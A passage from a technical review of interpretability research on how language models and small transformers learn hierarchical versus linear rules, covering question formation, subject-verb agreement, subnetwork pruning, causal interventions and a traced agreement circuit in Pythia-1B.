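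One of their results fits this explanation less well. In "The keys that the bear uses are on the table", the two verbs have different subjects, while in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", "keys" controls both verbs. If the need to track several subjects favored the structural rule, the "bear" kind of sentence should help more. But both kinds helped equally on questions, and the "unlock" kind helped more on tense. The distance between the main subject and its verb may matter more than the number of subjects.

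### Runs that settle and runs that oscillate

Even with the same data, some runs never settled on a rule. To measure this, Qin and colleagues saved each network every 2,000 training steps and tested it on disambiguating sentences. Their measure, total variation, is the average change in accuracy from one saved version to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Here T is the set of saved versions and Accₜ is the accuracy of version *t*. If accuracy rises steadily from 0% to 100% over 150 saved versions, TV is about 0.007. If it jumps back and forth between 20% and 80%, TV is 0.6.

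Models were trained from 50 random seeds on each of five mixtures of center-embedded and right-branching statements. In every mixture, the stable runs ended near either 100% or 0% on the disambiguating test, so each had learned to apply one rule consistently. The less stable a run was, the less consistently its final network followed either rule. Mixtures dominated by one kind of statement usually produced the corresponding rule. When 10% of the statements were right-branching, some stable runs learned one rule and some learned the other.

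None of this was visible in the usual measures, training loss and accuracy on familiar sentences, which were stable for every seed. All the runs trained on the original data scored 0% on the disambiguating test when their training loss leveled off. Many then improved, often with large swings in their scores.

Qin and colleagues use these results to explain why the networks Murty and colleagues studied switched to the structural rule late in training. They think the switch happens when some of the training data favors one rule and some favors the other, while a network whose data favors only one rule learns it without a gradual transition. This would also explain why training longer helps with some random seeds but not others.

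### Diversity of sentence structures

The proportion of center-embedded sentences affects which rule a network learns. The number of different sentence structures it sees also affects whether it learns a general rule at all. Qin and colleagues measured this diversity by counting the distinct syntax trees in the statements. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" count as one because they have the same tree.

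They used 50,000 questions and 50,000 center-embedded statements each time, and changed only the number of trees. The results fell into three ranges:

- **Fewer than 5 trees:** training was stable, but the networks followed neither rule consistently.
- **About 5 to 20 trees:** accuracy on the disambiguating test oscillated.
- **At least 50 trees:** training reliably settled on the structural rule.

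To test what networks in the lowest range had learned, Qin and colleagues trained networks on statements with a single tree and measured how many edits would turn that tree into the tree of each test sentence. The networks applied the structural rule to sentences with the same tree or a similar one, but guessed at random on sentences with very different trees. When the training statements had five trees, accuracy no longer depended on this distance. A network can therefore pass a disambiguating test by memorizing structures if the test contains only structures from its training data.

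More diversity doesn't always favor the structural rule. In another set of experiments, 99% of the statements were right-branching, and only the remaining 1%, which were center-embedded, varied in structure. The same three ranges appeared, but at high diversity the networks settled on the linear rule.

These experiments use a vocabulary of about 70 words, and the effect of data looks much weaker in natural text. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) prepared two kinds of training text from Wikipedia. One excluded sentences with deeply embedded clauses or a noun phrase between the subject and verb. Such sentences made up half of the other. They trained each model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 50 million tokens of one kind, then trained all the models further on English text without such sentences.

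When the first text was also English, the models that had seen the informative sentences chose the correct verb in 61.5% of constructed sentence pairs, compared with 56.0% for the others. Guessing would score 50%. The gain was only 1.7 points when the first text was German, 1.0 when it was Russian and 0.5 when it was Japanese. Transfer failed even from English to English when the researchers gave every word a different token number in the second text. The models therefore seem to have carried over something tied to particular words, not a general preference for structure. The informative sentences also included direct evidence against the nearest-noun rule, so even the small gain may not come from embedding.

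### The same data, different seeds

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studied the variation between seeds more closely by training 80 question-formation networks for each setting. When the share of center-embedded statements reached 10%, average accuracy on the disambiguating test jumped from near 0% to about 80%. The seeds were split, with some at 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Some seeds still learned the linear rule even when all the statements were center-embedded. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this training set may not have been diverse enough.

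The results also depended on the number of layers. With 90% center-embedded statements, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy, and few reached 100%. Most six-layer networks reached 100% but some scored 0%, which shows that the deeper networks applied their rules more consistently but didn't all apply the same rule.

A sharp split can be an artifact of scoring each answer as right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring the loss, which varies continuously with the probability of the right answer, and the split remained. They also cite earlier work which found that the starting weights and the order of the data contributed about equally to differences between seeds.

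An average over seeds can therefore describe behavior that no single network shows. Variation between seeds also affects work on a network's internals, since a circuit found in one trained network may not be typical of others with the same design and data.

### Finding both rules in one network

A single network can also contain the means to follow either rule. Ahuja and colleagues showed this by removing attention heads from trained transformers. They adapted a pruning method from Elena Voita and colleagues that works in four steps:

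1. Freeze all the weights of the trained network.
2. Multiply the output of each attention head by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. A network with six layers of eight heads has 48 gates.
3. Train only the gates, with a penalty for each one that stays open.
4. At the end, when every gate is fully open or fully closed, keep only the heads with open gates.

Training the gates minimizes

L(g) + λ · (number of open gates)

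where *g* stands for the gates, L(g) is the network's prediction error with those gates, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number of open gates can't change smoothly, so the method treats each gate as random during training and adjusts how likely it is to be open. For questions, L counts only the error on the first word, the auxiliary.

The choice of examples for L determines which subnetwork the method looks for. To find a structural subnetwork, Ahuja and colleagues used 100 examples from the disambiguating test set. To find a linear one, they used

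L(g) = L_ambiguous(g) − L_disambiguating(g)

which rewards the gates for right answers on the ambiguous training examples and wrong answers on the disambiguating ones. They also pruned with the training examples alone, to get a compressed version of the full network.

The table shows the results for a network after 15,000 of its 300,000 training steps, before it had switched to the structural rule.

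| Version of the network | Accuracy on the disambiguating test |
|---|---|
| Full network | 30% |
| Pruned on ambiguous examples | 23% |
| Pruned for the structural rule | 100% |
| Pruned for the linear rule | 0% |

The linear subnetwork was still perfect on familiar questions. Pruning on ambiguous examples removed about 80% of the heads, also without hurting performance on familiar questions. All the versions share the same weights and differ only in which heads remain.

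Ahuja and colleagues repeated the pruning every 1,000 steps. They could find a linear subnetwork from about step 6,000 and a structural one from about step 9,000, when the full network scored only 5%. Apart from occasional early spikes in the linear subnetwork's score, both could still be found throughout the rest of training, even as the full network moved toward the structural rule. The researchers found the same coexistence on the tense task and on simple agreement.

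They suspected that the ambiguous data was responsible, so they added 10,000 examples that fit only the structural rule to the original 100,000. The full network then learned the structural rule within a few thousand steps, and pruning no longer found a linear subnetwork. They tried 128 combinations of pruning settings, and the lowest score was 25%, the level of guessing. When they instead added 10,000 examples that fit only the linear rule, pruning found no subnetwork that was perfect on both familiar and disambiguating questions.

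Networks with 4 or 16 attention heads per layer gave the same results as those with 8, but with only one head, pruning on average found neither subnetwork. The full one-head networks still scored about 70% on the disambiguating test, higher than those with four heads. Ahuja and colleagues leave open what the one-head networks compute.

### Could pruning have created the subnetworks?

Choosing which parts of a network to keep is a form of training, and it might produce behaviour that the original network never had. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that one can approximate any transformer by pruning a larger transformer with random weights. Finding a subnetwork that follows a rule is therefore not enough to show that the original network had learned the rule.

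The danger is greatest when a method can remove individual weights. Ahuja and colleagues' method can only keep or remove each of 48 whole heads, and it can't change the heads it keeps. It also can't have succeeded just by fitting the 100 examples, because the disambiguating test has 10,000.

As a control, they also applied all three kinds of pruning to networks with random weights, and all three failed. If pruning a random network gave the same results, the subnetworks would not be evidence of what the original network had learned. *Break It Down* (2023), which also uses pruning to look for subnetworks, includes the same kind of control.

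Random networks are a fairly weak control because they have no knowledge of nouns or auxiliaries for a subnetwork to use. The networks trained with disambiguating examples are a better control because they had learned the task perfectly. Still, 128 attempts to prune them down to a linear subnetwork failed, so pruning evidently can't extract the linear rule from every network that has learned to form questions.

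Another objection applies even to trained networks. A closed gate sets a head's output to zero, so later layers receive inputs unlike any they received in training. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) warns that the remaining parts may then compensate in ways that don't reflect how the full network normally works, and uses activation patching instead. Neither control addresses this problem. The controls support the claim that training gave the network the parts needed for both rules, but they don't show that the full network runs two separate computations and chooses between them.

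### Shared heads

Evidence from another task suggests that the two kinds of computation can share parts. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) pruned BERT, a pretrained transformer, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut on this task is to answer yes if the sentences share most of their words, which fails on pairs like "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor".

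Bhaskar and colleagues pruned the same network in 12 separate runs, each removing half of its attention heads and MLP layers. The resulting subnetworks were all within 3 points of the full network's accuracy on ordinary examples. On one kind of sentence designed so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. When the researchers removed 70% of the components, almost every subnetwork followed the shortcut.

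Nine heads appeared in every subnetwork, whether or not it generalized, and four of them attended to words that the two sentences share. The same nine were already present before the network began to generalize. This overlap is evidence against separate, competing subnetworks, since those that generalized should then have used different heads from those that didn't.

Removing these "shortcut" heads from the full network made it worse at avoiding the shortcut. Removing one of them reduced accuracy on pairs like the doctor and the president from 86.7% to 45.4%. Removing three reduced it to 3.6%, while accuracy on ordinary examples dropped by only 2.9 points. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the network learned to generalize by adding heads that use the output of the simpler ones.

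In a network like this, a head that appears to follow a shortcut may be essential to the better rule. The structural and linear subnetworks that Ahuja and colleagues found could also share heads, because finding each one separately doesn't rule that out.

### What one component reveals about the rest

Finding a group of heads that computes either the structural or the linear rule doesn't show that the other rule is absent. In Ahuja and colleagues' networks, both rules were present for most of training. Checking that a circuit reproduces the network's answers on ordinary sentences doesn't help, since a linear subnetwork also reproduces them perfectly. The circuit and the full network also need testing on sentences where the two rules give different answers.

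A shortcut can have no visible effect until the input changes. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to recognize balanced strings of parentheses. On the training strings, counting the opening and closing parentheses gave the same answer as checking that they nest properly. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. But on strings where the two rules disagree, a few one-layer networks used neither and judged each string by its first symbol.

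That shortcut would have failed on half of the unbalanced training strings, so the networks couldn't have been using it there. Li and colleagues suggest that it was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar input.

Ablation can mislead for a similar reason. Li and colleagues ablated the attention patterns in these networks by making every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on the other strings often changed substantially. Some networks with heads that seemed to track nesting followed the nesting rule more closely after the ablation, so those heads had been working against the rule.

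The researchers also examined 79 question-formation networks that differed essentially only in their seed. In 59 of them, at least one early attention head reliably attended to the main clause's auxiliary just before the network produced the question. Of those 59, 76% scored above 50% on the disambiguating test, and 85% of all the networks that scored above 50% had such a head. The heads were therefore associated with the structural rule, but they weren't necessary for it, since ablating them changed average accuracy on that test by less than one point and left performance on familiar questions perfect.

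Li and colleagues identified these heads using familiar sentences, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait". In all of them, the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would also qualify. This may be why about a quarter of the networks with such a head didn't favor the structural rule.

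## Interventions on number and on clause structure inside trained models

Researchers can change a trained language model's internal vectors while it processes a sentence and check whether it predicts a different verb form. If they change whether a noun is encoded as singular or plural, they learn whether the verb form depends on that noun. They can also test why the model uses one noun rather than another by changing what it has encoded about the clause's structure and leaving the nouns alone.

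### Number units and a syntax unit in recurrent networks

Giulianelli and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the verb's number from an LSTM's activations after each word. Gulordava and colleagues had trained the LSTM on Wikipedia. On sentences where the LSTM later chose the wrong verb form, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared.

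The researchers therefore paused the LSTM right after the subject, adjusted its activations to move the classifier's prediction slightly toward the correct number, and let it continue. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense ones, so the network does use the number stored at that point. But the researchers chose when to intervene and supplied the correct number, so they did part of the work of finding the subject for the network.

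Lakretz and colleagues (2019) found the two number-carrying units mentioned earlier by zeroing each unit of the same LSTM in turn. Only zeroing these two consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on sentences with mismatched attractors. Zeroing unit 988 reduced accuracy on singular subjects with plural attractors from 87.2% to 54.2%, and zeroing unit 776 reduced accuracy on plural subjects with singular attractors from 92.0% to 48.0%.

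At each word, an LSTM unit updates its memory C as follows:

Cₜ = fₜ · Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · C̃ₜ

C̃ₜ is the new information, and the forget gate f and input gate i are values between 0 and 1. To carry the number of "boy" past "cars" in "The boy near the cars", a unit has to keep f near 1 and i near 0 until the verb. Both number units roughly do this, so some other part of the network must be setting their gates.

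Lakretz and colleagues found it by using the network's activity to predict how many phrases were still open at each word. One of the most useful units for this prediction, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to the main verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them. Its connections to both number units are exceptionally strong, and they push those units' forget gates toward 1 and input gates toward 0.

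Unit 1150 is a good candidate for part of the selection step, because it affects which noun's number is kept. But the constructed agreement sentences all begin with the subject, so a unit that preserved the first noun's number until the main verb would behave the same way.

The LSTM also has ten of the short-range units described earlier, which store the number of the most recent noun. Lakretz and colleagues found that the two long-range units almost always stored the correct number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units may cause these errors. If so, this network contains something close to a nearest-noun rule alongside a better one.

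### Swapping the subject in six structures

Finlayson and colleagues looked for a similar division in transformers. They sampled 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures and compared each prompt with a version whose subject had the opposite number. The table shows how the effects of individual neurons changed across the layers of GPT-2, and whether the nearest-noun rule gives the right verb.

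| Structure | Example | Nearest-noun rule | Effects in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete confuses | right | rise toward the last layers |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | right | rise toward the last layers |
| One adverb | The kids gently admire | right | peak in upper-middle layers |
| Two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | right | peak in upper-middle layers |
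| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | wrong | peak in upper-middle layers |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | wrong | peak in upper-middle layers |

Their measurements start from the ratio of the two verb probabilities. For a prompt with a singular subject, this is

y = p(plural verb) / p(singular verb)

The total effect is the relative change in y when the subject becomes plural:

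TE = y_swapped / y_original − 1

Suppose "is" is 20 times as likely as "are" after "The key", and "are" is 50 times as likely as "is" after "The keys". Then y rises from 1/20 to 50, and the total effect is 999. In GPT-2, the average effects for the two structures with an adjacent subject and verb were between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the model's size. Larger models didn't consistently have larger effects, and models with random weights had almost none.

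The natural indirect effect is the relative change in y when the researchers patch a single neuron with its activation from the swapped prompt:

NIE = y_patched / y_original − 1

If patching a neuron moves y from 1/20 to 1/16, its indirect effect is 0.25. A "neuron" here is one entry of a layer's vector, not an MLP neuron, and GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 of them per layer. Finlayson and colleagues averaged the effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer.

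When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effects in GPT-2 kept rising toward the last layers. When anything separated them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the very bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Transformer-XL, a model designed for longer contexts, showed the same contrast. XLNet, which trains on many orderings of each sentence, showed the same pattern for all six structures, with effects near zero in the last layer.

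Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two agreement mechanisms, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. They suggest that training on reordered sentences kept XLNet from developing the same split.

The fall to zero suggests a simpler explanation for part of the contrast. Patching the subject's vector in GPT-2's final layer can't change the prediction if another word follows the subject, because there is no later layer to carry the change to the last token. But if the subject is the last token, the patch affects the prediction directly. If the patches were on the subject's token, two patterns would therefore appear even in a model with a single agreement mechanism. XLNet's single pattern would also fit this explanation, since XLNet predicts each word from a separate placeholder.

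Masked models, which fill in a blank, complicate this explanation. BERT predicts the missing word at a mask token, which is always separate from the subject. Yet *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) reports two patterns in multilingual BERT and in single-language models for English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. It also reports them in XGLM, a multilingual model that reads from left to right. The paper leaves open whether there are two mechanisms or one whose output the models use differently depending on the sentence.

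### Is the adjacent pattern a proximity shortcut?

The nearest-noun rule doesn't explain the split in the table, because it also works for both adverb structures. A model that relied on a shortcut for nearby words might show a special pattern for adjacent subjects and verbs, but to explain this split, the shortcut would have to depend on the word immediately before the verb.

Memorized word pairs are unlikely to explain the agreement results. Mueller and colleagues repeated their analysis on common pairs such as "police officer" and "coaxial cable", and found almost no overlap between the 30 most important neurons for these pairs and the 30 most important for agreement. This control doesn't rule out a more general shortcut that matches the verb to the number of any noun just before it.

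Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2's choice of verb doesn't depend only on the adjacent noun, which counts against a strict version of the nearest-noun shortcut. In "The friends that the lawyer likes", the subject "lawyer" is right next to the verb "likes". Yet compared with simple sentences, an earlier plural noun such as "friends" greatly weakened GPT-2's preference for the correct verb after a singular subject and greatly strengthened it after a plural one.

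The models may still use a weaker shortcut, in which the noun next to the verb pushes the verb toward its own number whether or not it is the subject. In both structures where the subject is next to the verb, this shortcut and the structural rule favor the same verb form, so the neurons that matter there could implement either. In "The mother behind the cars", the noun next to the verb is an attractor, but a subject swap leaves it unchanged and so can't reveal its influence. Zacharopoulos and colleagues found that GPT-Neo had trouble with attractors only when they were right next to the verb, which gives some reason to expect such an influence.

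A direct test would use the neurons that matter in the adjacent case:

1. Find the neurons in the upper layers that have the largest effects when "The lawyer" becomes "The lawyers".
2. Run the model on "The friend near the lawyer" and "The friend near the lawyers". Patch those neurons at the last token from one run into the other, and measure the change in the log probabilities of "is" and "are".
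3. Do the same with "The friend that the lawyer" and "The friend that the lawyers", using a verb such as "likes" or "like".

In the third step, "lawyer" is the subject of the next verb, so any successful rule predicts a large change. In the second step, it is an attractor, so the structural rule predicts no change, while a proximity shortcut predicts a change about as large as in the third step. A small but reliable change in the second step would mean that the model reduces the attractor's influence without removing it. Adding an adverb after "lawyers" would show whether that influence depends on the noun being next to the verb.

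The closest existing experiment is a small part of *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026), a study of training in Pythia models. The experiment used prompts like "The subject near the attractor", where the two nouns differ in number, and replaced the attractor's vector with one from a matched control prompt. This moved the model toward the correct verb by 0.020 on the study's score at training step 256 and by 0.022 at the end of training. Both confidence intervals exclude zero, so the attractor's vector seems to push the model slightly toward the wrong verb.

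This result fits poorly with Michaelov and Arnett's finding that models start matching the verb to the preceding noun between about steps 128 and 512. A nearest-noun phase should have made the effect much larger temporarily, but the effect stayed small at every checkpoint that Dahiya and Blondin evaluated. They also replaced the whole vector, so their experiment can't show whether the neurons that help adjacent subjects also carry the attractor's number.

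### Neurons shared across structures

If a separate shortcut handled subjects next to their verbs, different neurons should matter in those sentences. Finlayson and colleagues compared the top 5% of neurons in each layer across sentence structures and found that the overlap varied. In GPT-2 Medium, the overlaps at layer 21 of 24 resembled the similarities expected from features such as whether the sentence has a relative clause.

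That is weak evidence for structural processing. The table of expected similarities gave double weight to the number of words between subject and verb, which is a fact about word order, and layer 21 matched that table best. In Transformer-XL, the attractor's number affected the overlap more than the kind of phrase containing it did. XLNet had less overlap than the other two models, which is surprising if it uses one mechanism for everything.

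The neurons may also partly cancel each other's effects. When Mueller and colleagues patched growing groups of neurons in XGLM on simple English sentences, the most important 4.5% produced as large an effect as all the neurons. The effect was largest with 16.5% and then declined, because many of the remaining neurons weakly favored the wrong verb. When a relative clause containing a singular noun separated the subject from the verb, almost every added group increased the effect.

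Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent pattern among GPT-2 Small's attention heads when they swapped subjects. They then set each head to zero, and only one had consistently strong effects. That head was in the first layer and always attended to the second word of the prompt. The second word is the subject in five of the six structures, so the head may depend only on position.

### Changing the clause instead of the number

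In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the main verb is outside the relative clause "that the officers love", so it agrees with "skater". In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) changed BERT's vector for the masked verb to encode that the verb is inside the clause, and tested the effect. The nouns' numbers stay the same, so a switch to "are" must come from a change in what the model encodes about structure.

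They first trained a linear classifier to tell from a word's vector whether the word is inside a relative clause. They removed the direction that the classifier used, trained another classifier on what remained, and repeated this until they had eight directions. A vector h is then the sum of its parts along these directions and a remainder:

h = h_rest + h₁ + … + h₈

To encode "inside a clause", they flip the sign of a part wherever necessary, so that every classifier gives that answer, and multiply all eight parts by 4:

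h⁺ = h_rest + 4 · (±h₁ ± … ± h₈)

Choosing the opposite signs encodes "outside a clause".

The training sentences kept other information out of these directions as far as possible. All the verbs were in the past tense, so the classifiers couldn't use visible agreement. The same words appeared inside and outside relative clauses, as "book" does in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies".

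The test used 1,750 sentences for each of five types of relative clause. Encoding "inside" in the middle layers made BERT more likely to choose the wrong verb when the two nouns differed in number. The average probability of an error, originally about 8%, rose by up to 14 percentage points. Encoding "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, though it was already low. On sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the reduction was up to 16 points.

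The control results matched the structural account's predictions. Ravfogel and colleagues found no significant change when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, and changing eight random directions didn't produce the expected pattern. Directions learned from one type of clause also affected sentences with other types, though less strongly, so the model's encoding of clauses is partly general.

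The classifiers could detect clause membership in every layer, but changing its encoding had the expected effect only in the middle layers. A model can therefore encode structure in layers where that structure isn't used to choose a verb.

These results are evidence that BERT uses clause membership to select a noun, which neither the nearest-noun rule nor the first-noun rule does. But the structural rule involves more than clause membership. In "The officers that love the skater", the subject of "love" is "officers", which also controls the main verb. A model that followed the structural rule would not switch to "skater", even if it placed the masked verb inside the clause. The same is true of passive clauses, such as "that was welcomed by the employee".

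Three of the five clause types are like this, and Ravfogel and colleagues report the average over all five, which can't show whether BERT uses the clause's subject or any noun in the same clause. Longer sentences such as "The skater that the officers near the car love" would help distinguish the two. If BERT treated the masked main verb as inside the clause, the structural rule would predict a plural verb, to agree with "officers", while a rule that used the last noun in the clause would predict a singular verb, to agree with "car".

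### Flipping the number itself

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, applied nearly the same operation to the same model, but changed number instead of clause membership. Their classifiers learned to tell singular from plural subjects. Their strongest intervention also used eight directions:

h̃ = h − 5 · (h₁ + … + h₈)

This reverses the sign of the eight parts and makes them four times as large. Doing this at every token in layer 8 reduced BERT's accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%. Results were similar in 25 versions of BERT trained from different starting weights. The directions seem specific to number, because changing them at words without number didn't make BERT worse at predicting those words, while changing random directions made it much worse.

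The size of this effect doesn't show that BERT finds the right noun. Changing every token probably reverses the attractor's number along with the subject's, so a model that followed the nearest-noun rule would also switch verbs. The experiments that changed only the subject's vector are more informative. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", changing the vector for "author" in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero, although "teachers" was nearer to the verb and unchanged. This rules out a strict nearest-noun rule, but the model could still be picking the first noun, which is also "author".

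The same change had no effect on sentences like "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. Changing both "author" and "admires" had no effect either, so BERT had apparently spread the number information to other tokens. By layers 10 to 12, intervening on the original directions at any token no longer affected the verb. When Hao and Linzen found new directions at the masked verb in layer 12 and intervened there, accuracy fell to 7.6%.

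Their experiments show how number information gets from the subject to the verb. Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment bears on how the model selects the noun that the verb should agree with, because it changes the model's choice without changing any noun's number. Its effects are smaller, perhaps because clause membership is only one of several cues BERT uses, or because eight linear directions capture only part of how BERT encodes clauses.

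### Successors in 2025 and 2026

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* extends the work on number to six larger or more recent models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. In each model, a single direction in the last token's vector is enough to control whether the verb is singular or plural. Reversing that direction after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

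Reversing the direction while a model writes freely produces text such as "all men is created equal". The reversal also affects "has" and "have", although the researcher found the direction using only forms of "be". But the direction has its strongest effect at the last token in the late layers, and by then the model has probably already chosen which noun the verb agrees with.

Removing the direction left all six models with scores of 0.25 or less, which is more surprising because a model with no information about number should score about 0.5. The test measures how often a model scores plural verbs higher after a prompt with a plural subject than after one with a singular subject. The prompts contain attractors whose number is opposite to the subject's, so the rest of the vector may push the verb toward the attractor's number. If so, the attractor influences the verb through a pathway outside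 the main direction. Swapping only the attractor after removing the direction would test this.

Some evidence suggests that number can also affect the structure researchers recover from a model. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) used a probe, a tool that reconstructs a sentence's syntax from a model's vectors. The probe did worse when the noun next to the verb had the same number as the subject, and it tended to link the verb to that noun. When the two nouns differed in number, the verb's form helped to identify the subject. The experiment didn't change the model's vectors. A probe may recover the correct link between subject and verb partly because they agree in number, so recovering the link doesn't prove that the model used it to choose the verb.

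## Agreement circuits: how they are traced and whether they select the subject

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues traced agreement down to single neurons in Pythia-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model with 16 layers and eight attention heads per layer. Their circuit consists of 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Swapping only these components' activations between "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors" reverses the model's average preference between singular and plural verbs. The circuit therefore explains in detail how number gets from the subject to the verb. Whether it also explains how the model picks the subject depends on the test sentences and on what the researchers measured in the attention head.

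### Necessity and sufficiency

Each pair of sentences has a base and a source. The agreement gap, G, is the average log probability of the verb that is correct for the base minus that of the other verb. For Pythia-1B, G is +3.48 on the base sentences and −3.48 on the sources, so the correct verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one.

Necessity measures how much of the gap disappears when the researchers replace a component's activations with their average:

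Necessity = (G_base − G_averaged) / G_base

Sufficiency measures how far the gap moves toward the source's value when they replace the component's activations on the base sentences with those from the source sentences:

Sufficiency = (G_base − G_swapped) / (G_base − G_source)

Averaging out the whole circuit reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%. Swapping the circuit's activations moved the gap to −2.29, so the circuit's sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%. After the swap, the wrong verb for the base sentence was about ten times as likely as the right one.

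A circuit can count as "sufficient" here without producing agreement by itself, because the rest of the model keeps running on the base sentence during the swap. A circuit could be 83% sufficient and still rely on other parts of the model to pick out the subject.

### The circuit in Pythia-1B

To find the attention head, Yao and colleagues measured the necessity and sufficiency of every head at the last token. The model has about 131,000 MLP neurons, so they first ranked these with relevance patching, a faster method from *RelP* (2025). It multiplies each neuron's activation by a gradient that estimates how much the agreement gap would change if the activation changed slightly. To reduce noise in this estimate, it computes the gradient on a simplified model whose nonlinear steps stay fixed at their current values.

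The researchers added a few neurons by hand, which gave them 21 candidates, and then dropped three that made little difference. They acknowledge that this involved judgment calls and that a smaller or better circuit may exist, but two other ways of scoring neurons also ranked all 18 remaining neurons in the top 35.

On "The guards near the doctor", the circuit works as follows:

1. At "guards", ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 become active and mark the noun as plural.
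2. At "doctor", the last token, head 7 of layer 13 (L13H7) brings this information forward from the earlier tokens.
3. Also at "doctor", eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 raise or lower the probabilities of the verb forms.

The first ten neurons are plural detectors that respond in much the same way to singular nouns and to words that aren't nouns. One in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that aren't nouns.

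L13H7 is 67% necessary and 68% sufficient by itself. Nearly all of this comes from one direction in its 256-dimensional output, since changing the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect.

Of the last eight neurons, three support the correct verb and five oppose it. Averaging out the five opposing neurons increased the agreement gap by about 25%. Yao and colleagues kept them because they wanted to describe the model's mechanism, not just find the parts that help.

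One of the supporting neurons, which promotes plural verbs, evidently responds to the number of the subject rather than that of the nearest noun. Its average activation is 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones. Activations in these neurons never fall below about −0.17, so an average of −0.06 means that the neuron almost never responded strongly after a singular subject. This held even though the neuron acts at the last token of the sentence, which is a plural attractor in about half of the singular-subject cases.

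The researchers compared the circuit with a much larger set of components, which contained L13H7, every MLP neuron at the subject in layers 1 to 12, and every MLP neuron at the last token in layers 14 and 15. This set had about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit but was only slightly more necessary (83%) and sufficient (88%). They left out the MLP in layer 0 because averaging its activations at the subject made the model's predictions much worse in general. They suspect that this MLP creates the number information that the circuit carries.

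### Changes after the behaviour has settled

Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2% of training, choosing both verbs correctly in 99.0% of pairs at step 2,000 of 143,000. The table shows how the components behind this behaviour changed afterward. The second column gives the approximate number of neurons at the subject needed to reach at least 50% necessity and 50% sufficiency. The other columns give the lower of each head's two scores, in percent.

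| Training step | Subject neurons needed | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4 | 30.7 | under 4 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

The number of important neurons fell sharply, and most of those that remained had been important from early on. All 21 important neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000. Meanwhile, head L13H7 took over from two heads in layer 15. Many neurons that had affected the verb through L15H7 later did so through L13H7.

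Yao and colleagues found similar changes in ten versions of a smaller model, Pythia-410M, trained from different seeds. The leading head changed in six of them, and none had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. Most versions also came to need fewer neurons. In two exceptions, training loss jumped suddenly, and the number of neurons needed rose again at those points.

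A circuit found at the end of training may therefore differ from the one that first produced the behaviour. If one head replaces another, that doesn't show that the model's rule changed, since both heads could carry the number of a noun that another part of the model picked. But the rule may also have changed, because the new head draws on different tokens than the old one did.

### What the test sentences exclude

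Yao and colleagues used sentences with a prepositional phrase to find the circuit, then tested it on other kinds of sentences. The first four rows of the table below show their main templates.

| Sentence type | Example | Subject is first noun | Number of the other nouns | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | yes | both | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | yes | singular only | 89% |
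| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | yes | singular only | 80% |
| No attractor | The guard | yes | none | 78% |
| Wikipedia sentences | The eyes of the monument | yes | both | 82% |
| Leading phrase | At the office, the guard near the doctors | no | leading noun singular only, attractor both | 85% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | yes | both | 42% |

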